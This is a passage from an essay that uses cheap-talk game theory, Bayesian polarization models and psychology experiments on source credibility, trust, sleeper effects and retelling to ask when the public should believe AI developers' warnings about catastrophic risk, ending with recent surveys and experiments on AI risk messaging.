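AI companies don't choose who hears a public warning. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a speaker whose statement reaches two listeners who act on it in different ways. In one example, a firm deals with bond raters and a union. It always wants the raters to think it is rich and the union to think it is poor, so neither should believe what it says in private. In public, a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other, so the firm may do best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

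Under their condition, public honesty is possible if the speaker's total gain across all audiences from telling the truth instead of lying is not negative, whatever the truth is.

They did not write about AI, but their reasoning can apply to a developer that wants investors to think its system is powerful and regulators to think it is ordinary. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| True state | Gain from investors by telling the truth | Gain from regulators by telling the truth | Total |
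|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and dangerous | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Ordinary | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A developer with an ordinary system would exaggerate its capabilities if only investors were listening, and a developer with a dangerous system would play down the danger if only regulators were listening. In public, where both audiences hear the same claim, both developers do better by telling the truth, so a listener can believe the warning.

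This result is fragile because it depends on false boasting earning less than the regulation it attracts would cost. Lawsuits from disappointed investors might keep the earnings that low. If boasting about an ordinary system were worth 3 instead of 1, false warnings would be profitable. If regulators were so harsh that admitting to a dangerous system cost 5 instead of 2, the developer would hide the danger. The threat of regulation can therefore make warnings more believable, but too great a threat can lead developers to withhold true ones.

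If the suspicion of regulatory capture is right, regulators reward alarm just as investors do, and neither audience deters the speaker from exaggerating. A listener then needs to know whether an alarmed government would make the company money or lose it money. The panic inside the laboratories after Coxon's posts suggests the company would lose money, but that probably depends on which rule the government adopts, since an incumbent might welcome licensing and dread a ban on training.

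Sometimes a speaker would be honest with a listener in private but not in front of a second audience. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. For example, a company might tell a government tester about a failure in private but deny it if customers were listening.

A developer may also prefer to say nothing definite. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who will each stay as long as she has a reasonable hope of getting it. The boss wants to keep both, so doesn't reveal who will win. Suppose investors would buy shares and regulators would leave the company alone unless they learned something new. With the payoffs above, a vague statement is worth 3 to a developer with a dangerous system and 2 to one with an ordinary system, while the truth is worth 1 to either. A statement that AI "could" be catastrophic may be vague enough that investors still buy and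 regulators still don't intervene.

Real warnings reach employees, rivals and foreign governments as well. In the original model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public, but this can fail in a more realistic model. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three types of speaker instead of two and found cases where talk is credible only in private. Laboratory experiments give the basic idea some support. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that speakers conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest talk, and that adding an audience changed what they communicated.

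### How the same evidence drives people apart

Both listeners in the first example became more afraid, though by different amounts, but people can also hear the same news and move in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when this can be reasonable. Two people who reason well can't move in opposite directions if the evidence depends only on the question at issue and they agree on how, but they can if something else also affects the evidence and they disagree about that. For example, two spectators may agree that white is winning a chess game but draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player, because they disagree about who is playing white.

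Listeners to an AI warning disagree about what kind of speaker is talking. The promoter in the first example couldn't push anyone's estimate of the danger below 0.2, because he warned equally often with and without danger. But some listeners think that a company that was afraid of its product would stop building it, or would keep quiet on its lawyers' advice. Suppose a promoter warns with probability 0.9 if the system is safe but only 0.5 if it is dangerous. The trusting listener's estimate of the danger then rises from 0.2 to 0.44, while the distrustful listener's falls from 0.2 to 0.16. The same warning moves them in opposite directions even though they started with the same estimate and agree about how each type of speaker behaves.

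Jern and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to reinterpret a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and each side became more confident in its view. Suppose Alice gives a 0.8 probability to the death penalty deterring crime and a 0.8 probability to most experts believing it doesn't, while Bob gives each a probability of 0.2. Each can blame the unwelcome study on biased researchers. Alice's probability that the death penalty deters crime then rises to about 0.88, and Bob's falls to about 0.12. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the original participants thought this way, only that the experiment can't rule it out.

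Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment with 417 people recruited online. Each participant saw a chart of how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes of disease a patient had, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the chart gave participants good reason to dismiss the test that disagreed with their first judgment. Among participants reminded that both tests couldn't be right, 43% in that condition became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, 40% in that condition became less certain, which was the most common response. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support," which seems fair, because prior beliefs changed people's reactions in the predicted direction but many people didn't respond as the model predicted.

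Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, applied the approach to climate change and trust in scientists. They surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians and told some of them, in a short text with a graphic, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those participants put the agreement at 91% on average, compared with 57% for participants who weren't told. In Australia, the information increased acceptance of human-caused warming most among strong supporters of free markets. In the United States, the strongest free-market supporters who saw it accepted human-caused warming less, and trusted climate scientists less, than similar people who hadn't seen it.

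Cook and Lewandowsky then fitted a statistical model to the answers to estimate how strongly people who rejected human-caused warming and distrusted climate scientists would expect the scientists to agree on it anyway. The estimated probability was 0.84 for Americans and 0.48 for Australians. They suggest that the Americans expected scientists to collude or fall into groupthink. The 0.84 corresponds to the promoter's 0.9, because someone who expects a group to raise the alarm regardless learns little when it does.

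The experimental effects were small, though. Free-market views seemed to change the effect on acceptance differently in each country, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cook and Lewandowsky cite another American study in which conservatives moved toward acceptance more than liberals did. Their own experiment compared separate groups, so they didn't observe any individual changing her mind.

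Moving apart may also be fairly rare. When *Contested science* gave people mixed evidence, only 11.9% of participants became more extreme about climate change and 8.8% about nanotechnology. Trust doesn't always explain why people move apart, either. *Understanding factual belief polarization* found that trust in science and the media mostly did not reduce disagreement over facts between people with opposing attitudes.

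### How an improbable claim lowers trust

A listener with no opinion of a speaker may form one from what he says. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of this by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In the model, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random. A reliable source will rarely say something improbable, so an improbable claim suggests that the source is unreliable.

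Suppose two listeners both give a speaker a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and he tells them that AI will wipe out humanity. The first listener raises her estimate of that happening from 0.05 to 0.14, but her trust in him falls from 0.5 to 0.09. The second, who works in AI, raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.82 and trusts the speaker slightly more than before, at 0.55. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how people who expect little of AI can come to distrust its makers without any prior grudge or thought about profit. A more modest claim would have lowered the first listener's trust by less.

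If somebody confirms a surprising claim, however, trust in the speaker rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because reliable sources are more likely to have made a true claim. Developers can earn trust this way with claims about software flaws, but not with a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm it if it were correct.

A competing model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows for sources who are wrong more often than right. For example, a buyer may take a used-car dealer's praise for one car as a reason to choose another. In simulations, groups that reason this way tend to split into opposing camps.

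Collins and colleagues tested whether people judge a source by its message. They gave participants claims attributed to a nurse or a drug addict, such as the claim that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. People lowered their opinion of sources who made unexpected claims and gave less weight to claims from sources they considered unreliable. The claims were brief and concerned everyday subjects, and the speakers had no obvious stake in an industry.

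### Sincere speakers and imperfect listeners

The first example is seriously flawed because it assumes that an honest speaker is also well informed. Many people in AI companies may be sincere and yet ready to warn whatever the facts, because they have long been convinced of the danger. We can add a believer of this kind, who warns with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a listener assigns probability 0.2 to the well-informed honest speaker, 0.6 to the believer and 0.2 to the promoter. After hearing a warning, she will be 77% sure that the speaker is sincere, but she will put the probability of danger at only 0.23, the same as the distrustful listener did.

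Resignations are also weaker evidence of danger when some of the people resigning are believers. If a believer has a 30% chance of resigning whether or not there is danger, the same listener becomes 99% sure that the person who resigned was sincere, but her estimate of the danger rises only from 20% to 24%. A resignation can therefore be strong evidence that someone means what he says but weak evidence that he is right. When Karpf denied that the insiders' belief is evidence for anyone else, he in effect treated them all as believers of this kind. His claim is too strong if some of them have seen failures in the systems that outsiders haven't.

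An executive's stake in the company makes his warning weaker evidence, but not worthless. If his sincere beliefs have come to suit the company, he might warn with a probability of 0.4 when there is no danger, compared with 0.1 for an equally well-informed speaker without that bias. A listener who was certain the executive had this bias would raise her estimate of the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.36 after his warning. The same warning from the unbiased speaker would raise it to 0.69.

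Nobody has measured these probabilities, such as how often honest companies warn about extinction when there is no danger. Reasonable people could choose numbers several times higher or lower. The calculations can show that a pattern of belief is consistent, or which assumption two people disagree about, but they can't show how dangerous AI is.

People also do not reliably reason this way. Farrell and Rabin remark that in real life people lie less, and doubt each other less, than game theory suggests they should. Listeners may therefore trust a speaker with a stake in being believed more than the models predict.

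Under Bayes' rule, a listener can't expect in advance to become more afraid on average. The trusting listener in the first example had a 39% chance of hearing a warning, which would raise her belief to 0.46, and a 61% chance of hearing none, which would lower it to 0.03. These average out to the 0.2 she started with. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst objects that real beliefs often drift in predictable directions as people sort themselves into like-minded groups. Someone who joins a circle of AI skeptics, or takes a job at an AI company, can guess which way her views will go. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that such drift can still be rational, but only if theorists give up some of the standard assumptions behind models like that of Jern and colleagues.

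## Experiments on who is believed and how warnings change in retelling

Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested whether listeners allow for a speaker's motives as Bayes' rule implies they should, usually by giving people the same message from different speakers. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of this research, concludes that highly credible speakers generally persuade more than less credible ones, although high credibility can sometimes make a speaker less persuasive.

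*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes one of the best-known experiments on who is believed. College students read articles on four topics. One article argued that shops should sell antihistamine drugs without a prescription. Half the students thought it came from a medical journal and half from a popular magazine. Across the four topics, a net 23% of students moved toward the article's position if its source was trustworthy, compared with 7% if it wasn't.

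The gap may not be due to trust alone, because a medical journal differs from a popular magazine in many other ways. In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess say that researchers almost always take a source's credibility as given. They invented a news outlet and randomly varied how credible it looked, which changed readers' trust in it for up to ten days. Looking more credible seemed to make its opinion pieces more persuasive on partisan topics but not on a less political one. The finding that credible sources persuade more is well replicated, but trust alone may have a smaller effect than the older experiments suggest.

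### Speaking against one's own interest

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave people a newspaper interview with Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, an invented criminal. When he argued for more lenient courts, opinion shifted slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as a respected public official who made the same case. People had little reason to trust Napolitano's character, but he had no selfish reason to ask for longer sentences, so they could more easily suppose that his reasons were good.

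*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) lists nine studies from 1942 to 1976 in which speakers generally seemed more honest and changed more minds when they took a position that was unexpected given their character or situation. There were exceptions, and few of the researchers had asked participants what they expected the speaker to say. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one about whom they had no expectations. If AI warnings work the same way, a company that sounds self-interested could damage its reputation and still frighten people just as much.

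Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) looked more closely at what listeners suspect. Participants read about a Western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech favoring the drastic change.

Some participants learned whether the lawyer's past tied him to industrial or environmental interests. Others learned whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. The speech persuaded people less when his past or his audience gave them a reason to expect it. But Wood, one of the experimenters, explains that the two kinds of information raised different suspicions.

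| | Reporting bias | Knowledge bias |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener suspects | The speaker knows the truth but will not say it | The speaker is honest but sees the facts through a distorting lens |
| What raised the suspicion | He was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear | He had worked for environmental interests |
| How listeners judged him | Insincere and unpersuasive | Sincere but less persuasive |
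| A comparable suspicion about AI | An executive warns of danger to impress investors | A researcher has spent years among people who expect a catastrophe |

Coxon's resignation mainly addressed the suspicion of reporting bias. It did little to address the suspicion of knowledge bias, which is in effect what Karpf suspects of AI insiders.

The participants started with no strong opinion about the river, whereas a forecast of human extinction meets more resistance. Wood predicted that if a claim is far from what listeners already think, they will call the speaker biased whether or not he has anything to gain. If this is right, a warning that goes against the speaker's interest works best on people who are undecided or nearly agree.

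### Whether danger sells

Everyone knew that Napolitano, as a criminal, would benefit from lenient courts. Listeners disagree about whether an AI developer benefits from warning of danger. Those who think warnings attract customers hear them as self-serving, like Napolitano asking for lenient courts, while those who think warnings drive customers away hear them as more like Napolitano asking for stricter ones.

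Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, studied how people combine a source's bias with its expertise. In five experiments, participants judged what a used car was worth. They sometimes had estimates from people who had examined the car, who might be skilled mechanics or not, and might be friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. Expertise strengthened a source's influence. A simple averaging rule of the kind they tested is

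judgment = [*own estimate* + *w* × (*stated estimate* + *correction*)] / (1 + *w*)

where *w* is larger for a more expert source and the correction allows for bias. For the seller's friend, who would be expected to quote a high price, the correction is negative.

Suppose two people rate the danger from AI at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a developer tells them it is 60. One thinks companies exaggerate danger because it attracts customers, and subtracts 20. The other thinks companies play danger down, and adds 20. If each gives the corrected figure the same weight as their own, they arrive at 30 and 50. If they consider the developer a great expert and give it three times the weight, they arrive at 35 and 65. The numbers are invented, but they show why stressing a developer's expertise might not bring listeners closer to agreement. Both become more worried, but the gap between them grows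 from 20 points to 30 because their disagreement about the developer's motive has more effect.

A company may also gain trust by behaving better than people expect of companies. *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication* (Peters, Covello and McCallum, 1997) used survey data to show that people's trust in a source of information about environmental risks depended on whether they thought it was knowledgeable, open and honest, and concerned about them. Trust in industry increased most when it seemed to care, and trust in citizen groups when they seemed knowledgeable, because these impressions contradicted negative stereotypes. Since this was a survey, it doesn't show that a company that starts to act caring will become trusted.

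A warning is consistent with the stereotype of an AI company that exaggerates its product's powers. People who hold that stereotype would be more surprised if a company admitted that its model fails at ordinary work than if it claimed that the model's successor could end the world, and by this reasoning they would find the admission more believable.

Listeners also care whether a speaker is trying to persuade them. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes a 1962 experiment by Walster and Festinger in which participants overheard what they thought were two graduate students talking in the next room, but was actually a recording. The conversation was more persuasive when participants thought the speakers didn't know anyone was listening. Some of the alarm inside AI companies might therefore be more convincing in a leaked message than in a post viewed 142 million times, at least until people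 suspect that the leaks are deliberate.

### Losing trust and earning it

In April 1992 Paul Slovic, the psychologist who had studied dread, asked 103 college students to imagine a nuclear power plant in their community and read 45 made-up news items about it, some good and some bad. According to the study's data record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), the students rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers if it were the only news they had heard.

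Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. The students said that a cover-up of a safety problem would greatly damage their trust, but that a year without any reported problem would do little to build it. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, called this the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He thought that bad events are more visible than good ones, that people find bad news more believable, and that distrust lasts because people avoid contact with those they distrust, which might otherwise change their minds. He saw distrust as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological change, and did not blame it on public ignorance or irrationality.

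However, the students were predicting their own reactions to imaginary news, and the bad items, such as a cover-up, were more vivid than most of the good ones, such as a year without problems. This difference may explain part of the asymmetry, since the one good item that gave outsiders real power did much better than the other good items. An AI warning is also hard to place on this scale, because a developer who warns is being open about something frightening.

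Later researchers asked whether the effect depends on what people already think of the managers. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on the nuclear industry and the food supply, in which both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon made a similar point in 2004 with a survey of about 400 people in Britain on genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but many people in Britain already disliked such food, so the bad news agreed with their existing view. People with a definite attitude tended to interpret events in line with it. This accounted for much of the asymmetry but not all of it, because undecided people also gave more weight to bad news.

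The asymmetry has appeared for more than one technology, and in people other than students, but it doesn't always hold. For AI companies, the effect of a bad event should depend on who hears about it. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitments to pause would confirm what its critics already believed, while a supporter might excuse it. Since most American adults already distrust the leaders of AI companies, good news about those companies reaches a mostly unsympathetic audience.

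### Whether distrust causes fear

People who distrust the managers of a technology usually see it as riskier. Distrust may cause the fear, or people may dislike the technology first and distrust whoever runs it as a result. In the second case, companies might not calm the public by becoming more trustworthy.

Poortinga and Pidgeon compared these explanations in 2005, using three sets of British data on genetically modified food. They concluded that trust in regulation reflected people's acceptance of the food more than it caused that acceptance. A general feeling that the food was good or bad accounted for much of the connection among perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance.

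All of these data came from surveys, which can't show whether distrust leads to fear or fear leads to distrust. An experimenter can change the level of trust and see whether fear follows. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) did roughly this in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, using invented news stories about a government agency's response to a local hazard. The agency was responsive to residents' concerns in some stories and unresponsive in others. In two of three experiments, people who read about public meetings full of distrust and controversy rated the risk higher than people who read about calm ones, although the information about the hazard was the same.

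Those readers may not have lost trust in the agency themselves, but may have taken the neighbors' anger as a sign that something was wrong. Either way, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that attacking a company's motives will make its warnings less frightening. When angry critics in a news story accuse an AI developer of manipulation, readers also see that people distrust those who control the technology.

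In his 2021 review of research on trust and risk perception, Michael Siegrist found that trust matters more for some hazards and groups than for others, and that few experiments had tested cause and effect. Trust is likely to matter most when people know too little about a hazard to judge it themselves. That fits advanced AI well, but it doesn't show whether distrust leads to fear or fear leads to distrust. Many of the Americans who fear AI and distrust its makers may hold both attitudes because they dislike the technology.

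### When the source is forgotten

Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks later. The net share who had moved toward the views in articles from trustworthy sources had fallen from 23% to 12%, as one would expect when people forget what they read. But for untrustworthy sources, it had risen from 7% to 14%. The students' skepticism had weakened mainly because they stopped connecting the content with its author, not because they forgot who wrote the articles.

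Psychologists call such a delayed rise the sleeper effect. It proved hard to reproduce, and by the 1970s some researchers wanted to give up on it. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues reported 16 new experiments and a replication of an older one. They produced the effect reliably only when people noted the message's main arguments, then learned of a reason to doubt it, and immediately afterwards rated how trustworthy the speaker was. To explain this, they proposed that the message and the reason to doubt it both fade, but the reason fades faster.

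Suppose a warning would add 20 points to someone's worry about AI on a 100-point scale, but the thought that it is a sales pitch takes off 15. If 90% of the warning's effect survives each week and only 60% of the doubt's, the added worry after *t* weeks is

20 × 0.9^*t* − 15 × 0.6^*t*

This is 5 points at the start and about 11 after four weeks. It then falls to about 2 points by week 20 as the person forgets the warning too. These figures are also invented, but they show that the person's worry can double without any new evidence and that the rise is temporary.

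Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The average rise in persuasion was small. It was larger when both the arguments and the reason for doubt made a strong initial impression, because the doubt has to suppress persuasion at first and the arguments have to be memorable enough to persuade people later. The rise was also larger when people were able or motivated to think about what they had read, and when the doubt came after the message. People who know in advance that a source is unreliable can dismiss its arguments as they read them, so they have less to remember.

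Albarracín's research group, the Social Action Lab, says that sleeper effects happen more when people are knowledgeable. A skeptic who reads a warning closely to refute it may therefore be more susceptible to the effect than someone who reads only the headline.

This suggests how the hype reading could turn into fear. An article quotes Coxon's claim that AI could "kill us all" and then explains that the AI companies are about to sell shares. The reader decides the warning is marketing. A month later, she remembers that somebody who worked on AI expects it to kill everyone, but not why she dismissed him. The order fits a sleeper effect, since the reason for doubt came after the message. But many people distrusted AI companies long before they heard any particular warning, so for them the doubt came first.

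AI warnings also differ from an article on antihistamines because their source is part of the evidence. Coxon's claim gets much of its force from being believed by people who build AI. A listener who forgets this loses the main reason to take the claim seriously, while one who remembers it may also recall that the companies have an interest in being believed. News reports also keep reminding listeners of the companies. It is therefore plausible but untested that people who dismiss an AI warning later come to fear what it described.

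### Retelling a risk

People who hear a warning from a friend may never learn who issued it. Psychologists study retelling with diffusion chains, in which one person reads something and retells it to the next, as in the game of telephone.

Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier (2015) studied how information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent in soaps and toothpastes, passed from person to person along chains of ten people. The information became shorter and less accurate as it moved along, and the versions in different chains grew less alike. Judgments of triclosan's risk were passed on more accurately than the facts, because participants adjusted the message to fit what they already thought and so influenced the next person. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases tended to become more extreme, even when the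 original message contradicted them.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, compared a topic that people dread, nuclear energy, with one they dread less, food additives. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, and formed seven chains on each topic. The first person in each chain read four articles that together made 21 positive points and 21 negative ones, then wrote a message for the next person. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person received the fifth person's message and the original articles in one branch, but only the message in the other. Both branches continued to an eighth person.

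At each step in the nuclear chains, a statement had a 37% chance of disappearing and a 43% chance of being distorted. The chance that a statement was new was 45%. The figures for food additives were similar. New material could come from the writer's own memory, as in "Remember Chernobyl?", one of the examples of a negative statement in the coding instructions. Jagiello and Hills then calculated how negative each message was:

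negativity = negative statements / (negative statements + positive statements)

The articles would score 50%, while the messages averaged 74% for nuclear energy and 65% for food additives. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food chains, and Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread makes a risk grow faster in retelling. However, the direct test found no significant difference between the two topics in how negativity changed along the chain. The nuclear messages were clearly more negative overall, but the experiment doesn't establish that their negativity grew faster.

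Participants also rated the topic as more dangerous after the task than before, by an average of 13 points out of 100. The increase was about the same for food additives and nuclear energy. The more negative the message they had received, the more their ratings rose. People who said they already knew a lot about the topic changed their ratings less and wrote less negative messages. This is consistent with the finding that knowledge strengthens the sleeper effect, because these participants gave their second rating right after the task rather than weeks later.

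People also adapt a retelling to their listener. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974), in *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain*, asked female college students to summarize a speech about legalizing marijuana for a partner who seemed to favor or oppose legalization. Judges who read the summaries thought the ones for supporters came from a more favorable speech than the ones for opponents. The difference became clearer the longer the students had to remember the speech. Someone describing an AI company's warning may therefore stress the share sale to a cynical friend and the danger to an anxious one.

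These chain experiments all started with material on a controversial subject, and none used a company's warning about its own product. Jagiello and Hills counted positive and negative statements, so their results don't show whether people keep mentioning a warning's source as they retell it. If they stop mentioning it early, the fifth person in a chain would have no reason to suspect a sales pitch. Retellers might instead keep the accusation of hype because it makes a better story than the warning.

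The findings on retelling come from few chains. Jagiello and Hills had 154 participants, but each message depended on the one before it, so in some respects they had only 14 independent cases. They recruited partly by advertising around two universities, in Britain and Luxembourg. Their work extended the triclosan result to nuclear energy, which makes it less likely that the drift toward bad news was specific to one chemical. But people had probably heard of both subjects before. Jagiello and Hills suggest repeating the experiment with invented risks, which would separate what retelling adds from what people already fear.

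If a company republishes the original version of a distorted warning, people may retell it more accurately without making it less negative. In the chains, the sixth person distorted 20% of statements when they had also read the original articles, compared with 61% when they saw only the message. But for nuclear energy, the messages from people who had read the articles were still significantly more negative than those at the start of the chain, and not significantly less negative than those from people who hadn't. With only seven chains on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction in negativity. Still, the results suggest that people can get more facts right and pass on mostly the frightening ones.

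## Experiments on warnings about AI

Other researchers have run experiments with warnings about AI itself. They have mostly varied what a warning says or compared people before and after hearing one, and have paid much less attention to who gives the warning.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Kayser-Bril and other critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on readers in three online experiments, run in February, May and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

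Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with the opening lines of an article. One group's headlines were about catastrophe, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so the style was the same for all three groups.

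Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table compares people who saw the catastrophe headlines with the control group. The last column is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if this figure is below 0.05.

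| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
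| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If catastrophe headlines distracted readers from immediate harms, their effects on ratings of those harms would be negative. Only one effect was negative, and it narrowly missed significance in May and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The headlines did make AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points, or 7% of the range of a five-point scale. In the June experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. Oddly, they rated the impact of both about the same, so many of them may not have been picturing everyone's death.

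The capability question is also ambiguous. Hoes and Gilardi realized after the first experiment that it might mix up likelihood and impact. It might also mix up the hype and catastrophe readings, because a reader who concludes that AI is immensely powerful but in safe hands could also give a higher rating.

The experiments measured attitudes just after participants read a few headlines. Critics who speak of distraction are often more concerned with editors and lawmakers, and Kayser-Bril's main example was the president of the European Commission. Although one person can easily worry about two things, a front page has room for only one lead story. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The experiments support him on readers' attitudes, but they didn't measure press coverage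 or policymakers' attention.

Longer texts can also change people's views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on the dangers of AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also had less confidence in safety testing, for which the same ratio was 37. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject of alignment warnings. The questions about testing and control differed before and after the reading, so the result on AI's effect on society is the most reliable.

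Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI that either did or did not describe the systems in human terms. This wording hardly affected their answers. What writers claim about AI may therefore matter more than whether they say that a model "thinks."

### From worry to action

People can become more worried without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. In its simplest form, this method gives each message a score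 of

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Respondents also only predicted their own behavior and did not have to sign anything. Each theme had just three messages, so a single badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and a different writer might have found a better way to talk about extinction.

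Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilize the public. They write that early warnings of the danger moved them to act, so they have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But the result supports the campaign strategy they recommend, which is to start with jobs and children and build rules that also cover catastrophes.

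They explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unrelated to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. They also suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with the message at all. That seems too strong, since catastrophe headlines did change readers' ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

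The paper also states that communication centered on existential risk has "not produced sustained mobilization." Its evidence, from polls and Google searches, supports this claim up to September 2025. In the polls, concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare, and searches for "AI regulation" rose only when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

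But the claim is now out of date, because it was made a year before the reaction to Coxon's posts. That reaction doesn't refute it, because page views and poll answers don't measure whether people stayed mobilized. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest tracking donations and memberships, which would be a better test.

People can reject extinction warnings without hearing them as hype. In 2023 Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyzed the reasons 342 Americans gave for disagreeing that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of the respondents, 36% thought other problems mattered more, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction and 22% thought AI wasn't a threat yet. One pointed out that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. The reported themes do not include a suspicion that the people behind the statement stood to profit.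 But respondents were asked about the statement, not its signatories, and the suspicion may have spread since.

### Newcomers and experts

Warnings may have more effect on people who are new to the subject. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed arguments and objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after and reported the answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

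About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The shift in the median overstates the change because respondents could only choose among seven ranges. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

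Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The two groups started with similar estimates. Perhaps the experts already knew the arguments or were better at spotting weak ones, but two people changing their minds is very little evidence for either explanation.

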